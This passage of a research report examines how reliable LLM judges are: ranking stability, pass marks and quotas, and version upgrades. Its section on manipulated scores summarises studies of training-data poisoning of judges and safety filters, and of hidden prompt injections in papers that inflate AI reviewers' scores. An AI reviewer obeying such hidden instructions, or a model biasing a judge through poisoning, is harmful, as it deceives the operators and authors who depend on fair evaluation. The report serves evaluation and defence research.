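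They also compared three judges on individual answers. The rank correlations were only 0.43 to 0.68, about the same as the agreement on the scores themselves. If the judges had differed only in strictness, they would have agreed much more closely on the order. These results are compatible with the correlations of 0.85 to 0.90 in LLMEval-Fair, which compare systems after averaging 100 answers for each. Judges can disagree about many single answers and still broadly agree about which systems are better.

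### What more prompts cannot settle

Even with unlimited prompts, a judge can misgrade answers systematically. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler et al., 2025) shows that when there are only two score levels, the true ranking can be recovered under weak assumptions, even from a poor judge's scores. With three or more levels, even infinite data may not be enough unless something else is known about the judge.

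The case of two levels needs only one line of algebra. Let g be the chance that the judge passes a good answer, b the chance that it passes a bad one, and q the share of a system's answers that are good. Then

pass rate = b + (g − b) × q

If g is larger than b, and both are the same for every system, a higher q always means a higher pass rate. The order of the pass rates is therefore the true order, and nobody needs to know g or b. The true values of q do depend on them, however. Suppose system X passes 60% of the time and system Y 50%. All three of these judges would produce those pass rates:

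| Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | X's true share of good answers | Y's true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

X is ahead in every row, but its true share could be 40% or 75%.

Now suppose the judge rates answers as poor, fair or good, worth 0, 1 and 2 points, and the leaderboard ranks systems by their average. The same ratings can come from a judge that makes no errors or from a lenient one that rates half of all poor answers as fair:

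| | X: poor / fair / good | X's average | Y: poor / fair / good | Y's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's ratings | 10% / 80% / 10% | 1.00 | 25% / 40% / 35% | 1.10 |
| Truth, if the judge makes no errors | 10% / 80% / 10% | 1.00 | 25% / 40% / 35% | 1.10 |
| Truth, if the judge is lenient | 20% / 70% / 10% | 0.90 | 50% / 15% / 35% | 0.85 |

Y is better if the judge is accurate, and X is better if it is lenient, because Y has more poor answers for the judge to overrate. More prompts would only make the percentages in the first row more precise.

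The simplex in the paper's title is the set of all ways to divide 100% among the score levels. With two levels, it is a line from 0% to 100% passes. The judge's pass rates for bad and good answers mark two points on the line, and every system lies between them. Moving those points changes each system's true share of good answers but not the order of the systems. With three levels, the simplex is a triangle, and the judge's typical ratings for truly poor, fair and good answers mark three points in it. A system's true mix depends on its position relative to all three, so moving one of them can change which system has the higher true average score.

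Extra information about the judge can settle the order. In the example, if the judge's only error is overrating poor answers, Y is ahead as long as the judge overrates fewer than 40% of them. People could check this by grading a sample of answers. The leaderboard could also report the levels separately. With either judge, X has fewer poor answers and Y has more good ones, so only their order by average score is in doubt.

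The result for two levels fails if the judge's error rates differ between systems. Suppose 50% of X's answers and 55% of Y's are good, and the judge passes 90% of the good answers from both. If it also passes 20% of X's bad answers but only 10% of Y's, X has a pass rate of 55% and Y about 54%, so X wrongly ranks above Y.

In Ayyagari's data, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, while all three Claude judges preferred Qwen. Gemini may have favoured its own answers, but a length limit had cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and the judges may have penalised truncation differently. Dalerci and colleagues found no significant evidence of favouritism in their three judges.

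### Order, tiers or scores

A leaderboard should report an exact order only where a paired test distinguishes adjacent models and a judge from another developer gives the same order. Ayyagari tested 15 orderings that seemed likely in advance, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in all ten runs of the main judge, but only eight held in every run of every judge that evaluated them.

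Tiers are better when the data cannot separate neighbouring models. A public authority choosing among the 16 models at the top of the German question-answering ranking could reasonably choose by price or energy use. However, the last model in one tier may be indistinguishable from the first in the next. Giving each model a range of plausible ranks avoids this problem.

Scores are useful to readers who need to know how much better one model is than another, for example to decide whether it is worth a higher price. They are comparable only if the judge, its instructions and the prompts are the same. On MT-Bench, the same ten systems averaged 7.6 out of 10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and 9.6 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a new version of the same judge can change the scores and the order.

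Developers who use individual verdicts as training labels, or to find prompts on which a new model has got worse, can't rely on a stable leaderboard. In Yorke's study, about a fifth of the outcomes changed even though nothing else had. These developers need several verdicts per prompt so they can set aside the prompts on which the verdict keeps changing.

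## Who gets through a pass mark when scores shift or are manipulated?

If an AI judge raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but more bad candidates clear a fixed pass mark (false acceptances) and fewer good ones miss it (false rejections).

Suppose a judge's scores average 75 for good answers and 55 for bad ones, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. With a pass mark of 65, the judge accepts 16% of the bad answers and rejects 16% of the good ones. If every score rises by 5 points, it accepts 31% of the bad answers and rejects 7% of the good ones.

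### Where operators use pass marks

Developers use pass marks to filter training data. For FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, Llama 3 70B scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, and the developers trained a classifier on those scores. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that they tried several pass marks and kept the pages that scored at least 3. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a pass mark of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), while a pass mark of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion. If the classifier scored every page one point higher, a pass mark of 3 would keep about four times as much text.

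Safety filters also need a cutoff. *Gate AI* (2026) describes a security filter that uses one cutoff for all its data sources, chosen so that at most 1% of harmless inputs cause false alarms. Above that rate, users reportedly start to ignore or bypass the filter. The developers also calculate the cutoff that would give 1% false alarms on each source. If these cutoffs differ widely, the single cutoff is wrong for some sources. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) makes the same point about judges' confidence scores. The likelihood that a judgment with a score of 0.8 is correct depends on the material as well as the judge, so a cutoff of 0.8 may not carry over from one domain to another.

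A release test may allow a model to fail on, say, 10% of answers. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts this limit for the judge's errors:

allowed share of flagged answers = f + (d − f) × allowed failure rate

Here d is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and f is the share of good answers it flags by mistake. If d is 90% and f is 5%, the limit is 13.5% of answers flagged. If the judge becomes stricter, and d rises to 95% and f to 10%, a model that really fails 10% of the time will have 18.5% of its answers flagged. To stay within the old limit, it would need a true failure rate of about 4%.

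Agents4Science, a 2025 online conference for papers written mainly by AI agents, used AI scores to decide which papers human experts would assess. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), the organisers' account, reports that three LLM reviewers scored 253 papers, experts assessed the 79 with the highest scores, and the conference accepted 48. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) puts the cutoff at an average score of 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 6. The experts could reject papers that the AI reviewers had wrongly passed, but they probably couldn't recover any that had been wrongly screened out, because they never received the other 174 papers.

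A stricter pass mark can make decisions depend on very small differences in score. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) studies judges that decide which answers earn a reward in training. A judge accepts an answer if the probability it assigns to the answer being correct reaches the pass mark. At the default mark, the judges accepted 62% to 87% of all answers and 18% to 55% of the wrong ones. To bring acceptance down to 35%, most judges needed marks between 0.97 and 0.998, and they then rejected many answers that they rated as probably correct. At a mark of 0.998, a change of 0.001 in a score can decide the outcome.

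### Harmless changes to the prompt

Scores can shift without anyone intending it. Researchers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, added one example of a four-point answer to the prompt of a judge that was scoring a financial advice assistant, and the scores of unrelated answers changed. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, then tested five judges that score responses from 1 to 5. They reversed or shuffled the order of the scores in the rubric, replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, or supplied a reference answer worth full marks.

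The table shows the share of scores that changed and the mean absolute change in points, for 2,780 responses from a benchmark called BiGGen Bench:

| Judge | Rubric reversed | Rubric shuffled | Letter grades | Roman numerals | Full-mark reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% / 0.29 | 23% / 0.27 | 18% / 0.21 | 17% / 0.19 | 46% / 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% / 0.29 | 31% / 0.36 | 20% / 0.23 | 20% / 0.23 | 39% / 0.49 |
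| Qwen3-32B | 29% / 0.33 | 26% / 0.30 | 25% / 0.28 | 29% / 0.33 | 38% / 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% / 0.53 | 35% / 0.40 | 31% / 0.35 | 33% / 0.38 | 36% / 0.44 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31% / 0.34 | 28% / 0.31 | 25% / 0.27 | 22% / 0.23 | 35% / 0.41 |

The 0.77 for Qwen3-32B may be a misprint, because it implies that each changed score moved by two points on average, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 points everywhere else in the table. Some of the changes are also rerun noise, but the amount is unknown because the study didn't include a comparison with an unchanged prompt run twice.

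Li, Dou and colleagues measured scores rather than who would pass, but their figures can be used to estimate how many pass/fail outcomes would change. A five-point scale has four useful pass marks (2, 3, 4 and 5), so the share of outcomes that change, averaged across those marks, is a quarter of the mean absolute change in score. Reversing the rubric would therefore change about 7% of outcomes for GPT-4o and 13% for Qwen3-8B, on average across these pass marks.

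Changes to the rubric's order or labels mostly left the overall distribution of scores intact, so rises and falls must have largely cancelled out.

The judges' agreement with human scores hardly changed either. When the reversed rubric changed 46% of Qwen3-8B's scores, its rank correlation with human scores went from 0.51 to 0.52. The order of the responses may still have changed, because two quite different rankings can agree equally well with a third. The study didn't compare the old and new orders.

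Reference answers had the largest effect for most judges. When the reference answer had a score of 1 to 4, DeepSeek and the two Qwen models tended to give other answers scores close to the reference's. A reference with a score of 3 would therefore probably make more answers fail a pass mark of 4, though nobody measured this. A full-mark reference generally gave the best agreement with human scores, so it's worth adding one, but the operator should then choose the pass mark again because more than a third of the scores will change.

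### Manipulated scores

Deliberate manipulation can raise scores much further. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies on security and LLM judges, including attacks on the judges themselves. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest effects in this field. The researchers tampered with a judge's training data so that the judge would favour one party's model. When they had the most control over the data, that model's average score rose from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. GPT-4o-mini gave the same model's answers an average of only 1.6, so they were still poor.

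When the attacker had much less control over the training data, the effect was small and unreliable. The average score rose by 1 point in one version of the attack and fell slightly in two others.

Tong and colleagues measured scores in this experiment, but they also report how often the favoured model got a 5, which is its pass rate when the pass mark is 5. That rate rose from 0% to 94%. The attack probably changes rankings too, because a model that goes from 1.5 to 4.9 will overtake most rivals. In a separate pairwise comparison test, a tampered judge preferred the favoured model to a fixed rival 95% of the time, up from 22.5%.

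A test on a safety filter measured accept and reject decisions directly. Tampering raised the share of harmful prompts that the filter let through from 45% to 83%. The filter's accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 93%, so a routine accuracy check would have missed the attack.

Some scientists have tried to influence AI reviewers too. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv with instructions that were invisible to human readers but not to a language model. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, measured how well such instructions work. They added them to 100 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and had five models rate the papers from 1 to 10:

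| AI reviewer | No manipulation | Strongest fixed instruction | Instruction refined against the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 8.94 | 9.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.06 | 9.86 | 10.00 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 6.97 | 6.99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.07 | 9.61 | 9.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.38 | 7.84 | 8.83 |

The last column is somewhat inflated because it uses the highest rating from several rounds. Zhou and colleagues measured scores, not the order of the papers or which ones a conference would accept. GPT-5's average rose by 1.24 points, which could have left the order intact. DeepSeek's order can't have survived, since practically every paper ended up with a 10.

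As a defence, they told DeepSeek to look for hidden instructions before scoring, and the average score fell from 10.00 to 7.27, close to the original 7.06. That average can hide wrong decisions, because 25 papers still scored more than 1.5 points above their original rating and 17 scored more than 1.5 points below it. Removing the hidden text in a separate step worked better, leaving three papers too high and none too low. But the combined check caught only 24% of the instructions that attackers designed to escape it.

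Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, came closest to measuring the accepted set. They had 12 models rate 898 conference papers, with and without a hidden instruction, and counted how many papers reached a score of 8. Here are the results for six of the models on papers from NeurIPS 2022, about half of which the conference had accepted:

| AI reviewer | Papers at 8 or above, no manipulation | Remaining papers whose score rose | Remaining papers that reached 8 |
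|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 96% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 74% | 65% |
| Qwen3-235B | 52% | 45% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 13% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.3% | 22% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 10% | 0% |

With a pass mark of 8 and no manipulation, one judge accepted almost three quarters of the papers and another accepted almost none. Llama 3.3 70B gave 93% of these papers at least an 8. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) likewise found that many models favour accepting more than 95% of papers without any manipulation. Authors have little reason to attack a judge that rejects almost no papers.

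The bottom three models resisted the hidden instruction well, but their strict scoring also helps keep papers below the pass mark. GPT-5.4-mini raised the scores of 22% of the papers, and none reached 8, but some might have passed if the mark were 6. Some of those increases may also be due to variation between runs, which the study didn't measure.

Authors can raise a paper's score without hidden text. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), rewording only the abstract significantly improved the AI ratings of about 38% of rejected conference papers. Those papers gained an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini, but the average gain over all papers would be much smaller. A paper also counted as a success if any of three kinds of rewording worked, which makes chance successes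 more likely.

The attack worked best on papers the AI reviewer had clearly rejected. More than half of them improved significantly, by at least 1.25 points on average, compared with under 30% of borderline papers, which gained about 0.75. Some reviews went from 3 (reject) to 6 (borderline accept). This is a problem for operators who send only borderline cases to a person, because a paper can jump from well below the mark to above it. The study measured scores and recommendations, not the order of the papers, but if every author used the attack, the weakest papers would tend to gain the most, so the order would probably change.

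### Pass mark or quota

A quota stops general inflation but is more vulnerable when only some candidates cheat. Take a large pool with normally distributed scores, and set a pass mark and a quota that each accept 30% of honest candidates. Then let some candidates, chosen at random, inflate their scores by one standard deviation:

| Who inflates | Pass mark: honest candidates accepted | Pass mark: inflated candidates accepted | Quota: honest candidates accepted | Quota: inflated candidates accepted |
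|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | – | 30% | – |
| One in ten | 30% | 68% | 26% | 64% |
| Everyone | – | 68% | – | 30% |

If all candidates inflate their scores, the pass mark accepts more than twice as many of them, while the quota accepts the same people as before. If one in ten inflates, honest candidates lose no places under the pass mark but lose about one in nine of all places under the quota, which gives them a reason to start cheating too.

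Overtaking a rival can take more score inflation than reaching a pass mark. In the five-candidate example, B passes with a score of 70 but has to beat C's 71 to take one of three places. If B does, C loses its place even though its own score hasn't changed.

Two studies measured manipulation under something like a quota. Tong and colleagues tampered with a model that ranks documents for a search system, and it ranked a planted document first for 97% of queries. *Are We There Yet?* (2024) replaced some human reviews of conference papers with manipulated AI reviews and tracked which papers stayed in the top 30%. Papers from anywhere in the original ranking, including the bottom 30%, could move into the top 30%.

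A quota also fails when inflation pushes every paper to the top of the scale. If all 100 papers score 10, as they practically did with DeepSeek, a quota of 30 amounts to picking papers at random.

The other drawback of a quota is that it accepts bad candidates in a poor batch and rejects good ones in a strong batch. If only 10 of 100 papers are good and there are 30 places, even a perfect judge has to accept 20 bad ones. If 50 are good, it has to reject 20 good ones. Big conferences seem to use something like a quota. According to figures cited in *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026), ICLR accepted 32% of 11,603 submissions in 2025 and 31% of 7,262 in an earlier year. But the rates could also be similar because the average quality of submissions stayed the same.

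A quota makes little sense for a safety filter. Blocking the most suspicious 1% of messages would block harmless ones on a quiet day and let most of the harmful ones through during a large attack. Quotas suit training data better, because developers usually want a certain amount of text. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes a relative cut that keeps documents scoring above the collection's median on all three of accuracy, engagement and teaching structure. The share it keeps isn't fixed. It would be 12.5% if the three scores were unrelated and 50% if they ranked the documents identically.

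Operators can also set a pass mark and then choose a limited number of the candidates who reach it. The limit caps how many get through even if everyone's scores rise, and the pass mark keeps out a weak batch as long as its scores aren't inflated. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* proposes this for conferences, with an AI judge screening out papers that aren't ready for review and people ranking the rest. An author who fools the AI judge would still need a high enough ranking from the human reviewers to be accepted.

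### A misplaced mark or a judge that can't tell

Resetting the pass mark undoes a uniform shift, but it can't help if the judge has stopped telling good answers from bad ones. The table returns to the judge from the start of this section and adds one whose scores average 66 for good answers and 64 for bad ones, with the same standard deviation of 10:

| Judge | Mark of 65: bad accepted / good rejected | Mark of 70: bad accepted / good rejected |
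|---|---|---|
| Original | 16% / 16% | 7% / 31% |
| Every score 5 points higher | 31% / 7% | 16% / 16% |
| Good and bad answers score almost the same | 46% / 46% | 27% / 66% |

For the judge in the last row, raising the mark to 70 only exchanges false acceptances for false rejections.

Researchers measure this ability with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a safety judge, it is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful response gets a higher harm score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect judge gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. The AUROC doesn't depend on the cut or change when a constant is added to every score. In the table it is 0.92 for the first two judges and 0.56 for the third.

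*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found values like the third judge's in real safety judges, which researchers use to count how often an attack gets a model to produce harmful text. It collected 6,642 human labels for the outputs of four open models under five kinds of attack, and tested four judges on them. It looked at three changes that can confuse a judge: attacks distort the text, models differ in style, and some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise.

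On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges' accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. One judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs for unmodified harmful requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. For another judge, JailJudge, the AUROC on Llama's outputs ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so no pass mark would have made it reliable. Averaging the judges' scores didn't help much, and on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

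These figures describe difficult cases, because people labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This leaves out most of the plain refusals that nearly any judge would recognise, so accuracy over all outputs would probably be much higher. All four judges are also fairly old, and newer models may do better.

Difficult cases still matter because researchers count flagged outputs as successful attacks. One attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, which gives a judge many chances to flag something harmless. It appeared to be the most successful attack in one comparison, but came last after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

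An operator needs human labels for recent inputs to find out whether the pass mark is misplaced or the judge can no longer tell good answers from bad. Comparing cuts between sources, as *Gate AI* does, isn't enough, because even a useless judge has some cut that gives 1% false alarms. In the example, when the mark is set to let through only 1% of bad answers, the first two judges each accept 37% of the good ones, but the third accepts under 2%.

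*A Coin Flip for Safety* also offers a smaller benchmark of the 41 types of request, out of 100, that judges handled best. Average accuracy on these was 70%, which is probably optimistic because the researchers used the same data to choose the types and to measure accuracy. Leaving out the hard requests may be reasonable when comparing attacks, but a safety filter has to handle them too.

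## What changes when a judge is replaced by a newer version?

An operator who has set a pass mark or published a leaderboard with one judge often can't keep using that judge. Anthropic commits to only 60 days' notice before it retires a public model from its own platforms (*Model deprecations*). It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both Ayyagari and Sunkavalli tested as a judge, on November 30, 2026. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice, and will shut down GPT-4.1, the judge in Yorke's leaderboard experiments, on January 14, 2027. Operators can keep the same weights for as long as they like if they run an open model on their own hardware.

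In *OneDayAgent* (2026), a paper on an AI agent for long tasks, the developers had to replace their judge because Gemini 3 Pro, which they had used to score a run in March, was no longer available to them by July. They rescored the same run with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the result fell from 80.4% to 77.3%. The new judge was stricter in several ways, such as checking whether files existed instead of accepting the agent's claim to have made them. The developers rescored only one run, so the comparison can't show whether the new judge would also rank agents differently.

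Zhang and Yang designed their October 2026 study to measure changes in level, order and resolution on the same set of objects.

### Offset, weights and slope

They model a judge's score as

score = g(weighted sum of criteria + offset)

The criteria are the judge's assessments of qualities such as soundness and novelty, and g is an increasing function that converts the total into a score. A new version can change the offset, the weights or the slope of g.

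The table shows three possible replacements for a judge that gives soundness and novelty equal weight. One adds a point to every score, one gives soundness three quarters of the weight, and one moves each score nine-tenths of the way toward 7 and rounds the result.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | New offset | New weights | Flatter slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
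| Q | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| R | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5.75 | 7 |
| S | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Adding 1 to the old scores gives the scores with the new offset. With the flatter slope, the new scores no longer contain any information about which proposal is better.

Recalibrating the old scores with an increasing function can't reproduce the effect of the new weights. P and Q both scored 6, so any function of the old score must give them the same new score, but the new version gives them 7 and 5. An increasing function must also keep R above P, but the new version puts P above R. More generally, Zhang and Yang prove that if the proposals are varied enough, an increasing function can convert every old score into the new one only when the new weights are a positive multiple of the old ones.

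### Three upgrades, one set of proposals

Zhang and Yang tested three upgrades of open models: Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, Gemma 3 to 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2. They froze the weights, and they registered the prompts and analysis code before each stage of the study.

The 348 research proposals came from *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which extracted proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, left out the results, and labelled the proposals using the reviewers' soundness scores. The reviewers had read the full papers, so some of the flaws they found may not be visible in the proposals.

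Forty-eight proposals served as anchors, a fixed reference set that both versions score. Twelve were clean, 12 were flawed and 24 were ordinary. The other 300 formed the pool, and the main comparisons for Qwen and Gemma used 220 of them. In this table, shifts and separations are in standard deviations:

| Upgrade | Shift in average score | Kendall's τ, old against new | Kendall's τ, rerun of old / new | Top 30% that changed | Separation of clean and flawed anchors |
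|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.68 | 37% | 1.9 → 3.2 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 0.70 / 0.82 | 39% | 1.0 → 3.9 |
| Mistral 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 0.34 / 0.76 | 59% | 0.7 → 0.2 |

**Qwen**'s new version differed from the old one mostly in the overall level of its scores. The shift was nearly the same on the anchors (0.31) as on the pool, and the new version's ranking agreed with the old version's only slightly less than a rerun of the old version did.

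The new version of **Gemma** ranked the proposals in a different order. Its average score hardly moved, and the small shift could be due to chance. But it was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. Zhang and Yang treat this reversal as a sign of reordering, but a judge that spread its scores more widely would produce the same pattern without changing the order. The correlation of 0.51 is better evidence of reordering because it is well below both rerun values.

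The new order also seems better. Gemma 4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five models.

Mistral's newer version no longer distinguished between most proposals, giving 93% of the pool the same score and leaving 86% of pairs tied. At most 14% of pairs can therefore have reversed, and the low correlation comes mainly from ties. The model still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the clean ones.

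The collapse depended on the prompt's wording and on the task. Paraphrasing the prompt reduced the share of anchors with the most common score from 90% to 65%, although the scores were still much less spread out than the old version's. On 48 pieces of code, half with a planted bug, the new version was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient than the old one but still separated good code from bad. Testing the upgrade only on code would therefore not have revealed the collapse on research proposals.

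Newer versions might score differently because they know more about the subject. To test this for Qwen and Gemma, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of each model the same facts about each proposal. The gap between versions shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations, and irrelevant facts reduced it at least as much. Zhang and Yang deliberately left the proposals' flaws out of the relevant facts, so an expert's notes might have more effect.

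### How much of the change is noise?

If a new version changed only the offset, its ranking should agree with the old one about as well as a rerun does. All three upgrades fell below that level, slightly for Qwen and much further for Gemma.

A second check shows the difference between Gemma and Qwen more clearly. Zhang and Yang had both versions of each model score the pool twice, then calculated how much each proposal's score changed between versions in each pass. For Gemma, the two sets of changes had a correlation of 0.81, so mostly the same proposals gained or lost each time. For Qwen, the correlation was only 0.25, so most of the variation between proposals in how much their scores changed was noise.

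The evidence on the top 30% is less consistent. Zhang and Yang report that the upgrade changed more of the top group than the average rerun did, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. The Gemma and Mistral figures don't match the table. Rerunning Gemma's two versions changed 24% and 11% of the top group, and the upgrade changed 39%, which is about 22 points more than the average rerun, not 35. The same subtraction gives about 39 points for Mistral, not 14. Tied scores may have been broken differently in the two calculations, which would matter most for Mistral. Both calculations show more change from the upgrade than from a rerun, but the correlations are a safer measure of how much more.

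When the new Mistral was rerun, only 2.7% of its top 30% changed, the lowest share of the six models. The share was this low only because many proposals had identical scores and a fixed tie-breaking rule picked the same ones each time.

### Recalibrate, rescore or withhold

Zhang and Yang recommend that operators recalibrate after a change of level, rescore the candidates after a change of order, and withhold a judge that has lost its resolution.

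Recalibration worked best where the shift was large. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the pool, and the monotone map described earlier cut disagreement at the pass mark from 33% to 19%. The map did not help with a quota, where 27% of the top 30% differed between the two models, compared with 18% between two runs of GPT-5.5.

For Qwen, where the shift was smaller, the best map reduced the average error in predicting a new score only from 0.83 to 0.81 points. For Gemma, every map that Zhang and Yang tried predicted the new scores worse than the unadjusted old scores did. The old Gemma had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, so they gave almost no information about how to convert scores outside that range.

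Rescoring everything with the new version avoids these errors, but a fixed pass mark may still need to change because the new scores may be higher or lower overall. If the operator can rescore only some of the candidates, recalibrating the old scores helps put both groups on one scale. In a simulation with Qwen, this raised agreement with a full rescore on the top 30% from 78% to 83%. With a more elaborate statistical model and 80 to 150 new calls, agreement reached 90% to 94%.

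Leaderboards are an easier case, because they average over many questions. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with 53 model configurations on its leaderboard, publishes a leniency offset for each of five judges. Scores from Gemini 3 Flash were too high by 0.36 on the benchmark's ability scale, and applying the offset reduced the error to 0.04. No model was then more than two places from its position in the joint ranking. This is a fairly easy test, because the joint ranking includes each judge's verdicts. A new version of any judge would also need its own offset.

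In Sunkavalli's essay data, Nova Lite, a cheap and very strict model from Amazon, wrongly failed 56% of all essays at a pass mark of 600 out of 1000, if the human scores are taken as correct. Calibrating the model by adding a constant to its scores, estimated from 100 human-scored essays, reduced wrong failures to 10% but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of the essays still got the wrong outcome.

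### An audit with 200 calls

To decide which response is needed, Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls on the anchors, before the new version scores anything important. It asks three questions in order:

| Question | Sign of a problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | More than half of the scores are identical, or clean and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Withhold the new version |
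| Has the order changed? | τ between versions is below the rerun τ of both | Rescore, or keep the old version |
| Has only the level changed? | More than 10% of decisions at the pass mark differ | Recalibrate |

Answering the first question requires both signs. The new Mistral's anchors were 0.24 standard deviations apart, so close to the limit that the separation test alone triggered the alarm in only 51% of resampled anchor sets. The share of identical scores is far from its limit and is a much more dependable sign.

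The second test is too sensitive to be useful in its current form. On the anchors, τ between Qwen's versions was 0.65, below the rerun values of 0.78 and 0.72. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, it was 0.85, below the rerun values of 0.89 and 0.92. Under the audit's rule, both upgrades call for rescoring, yet Zhang and Yang prescribe recalibration for both. The test counts even the smallest shortfall as a change of order. Setting a minimum difference, or using a confidence interval for the difference, would help separate Gemma's case from Qwen's.

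Zhang and Yang set the thresholds by convention and wrote them down only after they had some of the results. They then kept the thresholds fixed and tried the audit on two new pairs, GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash to Pro. The result both times was a recommendation to recalibrate. But those trials applied only the thresholds for separation and for disagreement at the pass mark, so they didn't test the question about order. Five upgrades are also too few to show how often each kind of change occurs, and nearly all the evidence comes from research proposals.

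Anchors can also understate or overstate a change. For the GPT pair, 12.5% of decisions differed on the anchors and 33% on the pool. For Gemma, the shift was 0.30 on the anchors and 0.11 on the pool. An operator with only a few hundred candidates might as well rescore them all, since that costs about the same as the audit and measures the change on the candidates that matter. The audit makes more sense for a large collection, or for a judge that will mainly score future candidates.

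### Changes that nobody announces

A provider can also change a model without changing its name. If a product's average score then falls, its developers can't tell whether the product or the judge has changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes mixing anchors, which are items labelled by humans, into the items that the judge scores. Changes to the product can't affect the anchors, so if their scores move relative to the human labels, the judge must have changed.

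Li simulated a silent change by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one anchor call for every five items, the monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one call for every 20 items, it detected the switch in only four of 60 runs on each dataset. Detection was also slow, typically coming about 500 items after the switch.

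Repeated checking needs a statistical test designed for it. When Li recalculated an ordinary significance test after every new anchor score, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for Li's monitor.

Sunkavalli found that scoring 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of five version changes at least 86% of the time. The fifth, a shift of 19 points out of 1000, needed about 100 essays. Scores shifted in both directions, even within one model family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored essays 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. If a school switched from 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its pupils' scores would drop sharply even if their writing was just as good. The correlation with human scores would not have revealed the shift, because it rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53.

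Both monitors track the average, so they would be poor at detecting a change like Gemma's, where rises and falls nearly cancelled out. An operator who relies on a quota should also compare the order of the anchors before and after the judge is replaced.

### Is the newer version at least more accurate?

In July 2026, Yang and colleagues tested whether accuracy changes between versions of a judge that chooses the better of two responses. They used four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. Comparing each model with the next size or release on three sets of human-labelled pairs gave 18 comparisons. Only two showed a significant change in accuracy after correction for the number of tests. Both were between the two smallest Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. On LLMBar, accuracy was 46% for the smaller model and 62% for the larger.

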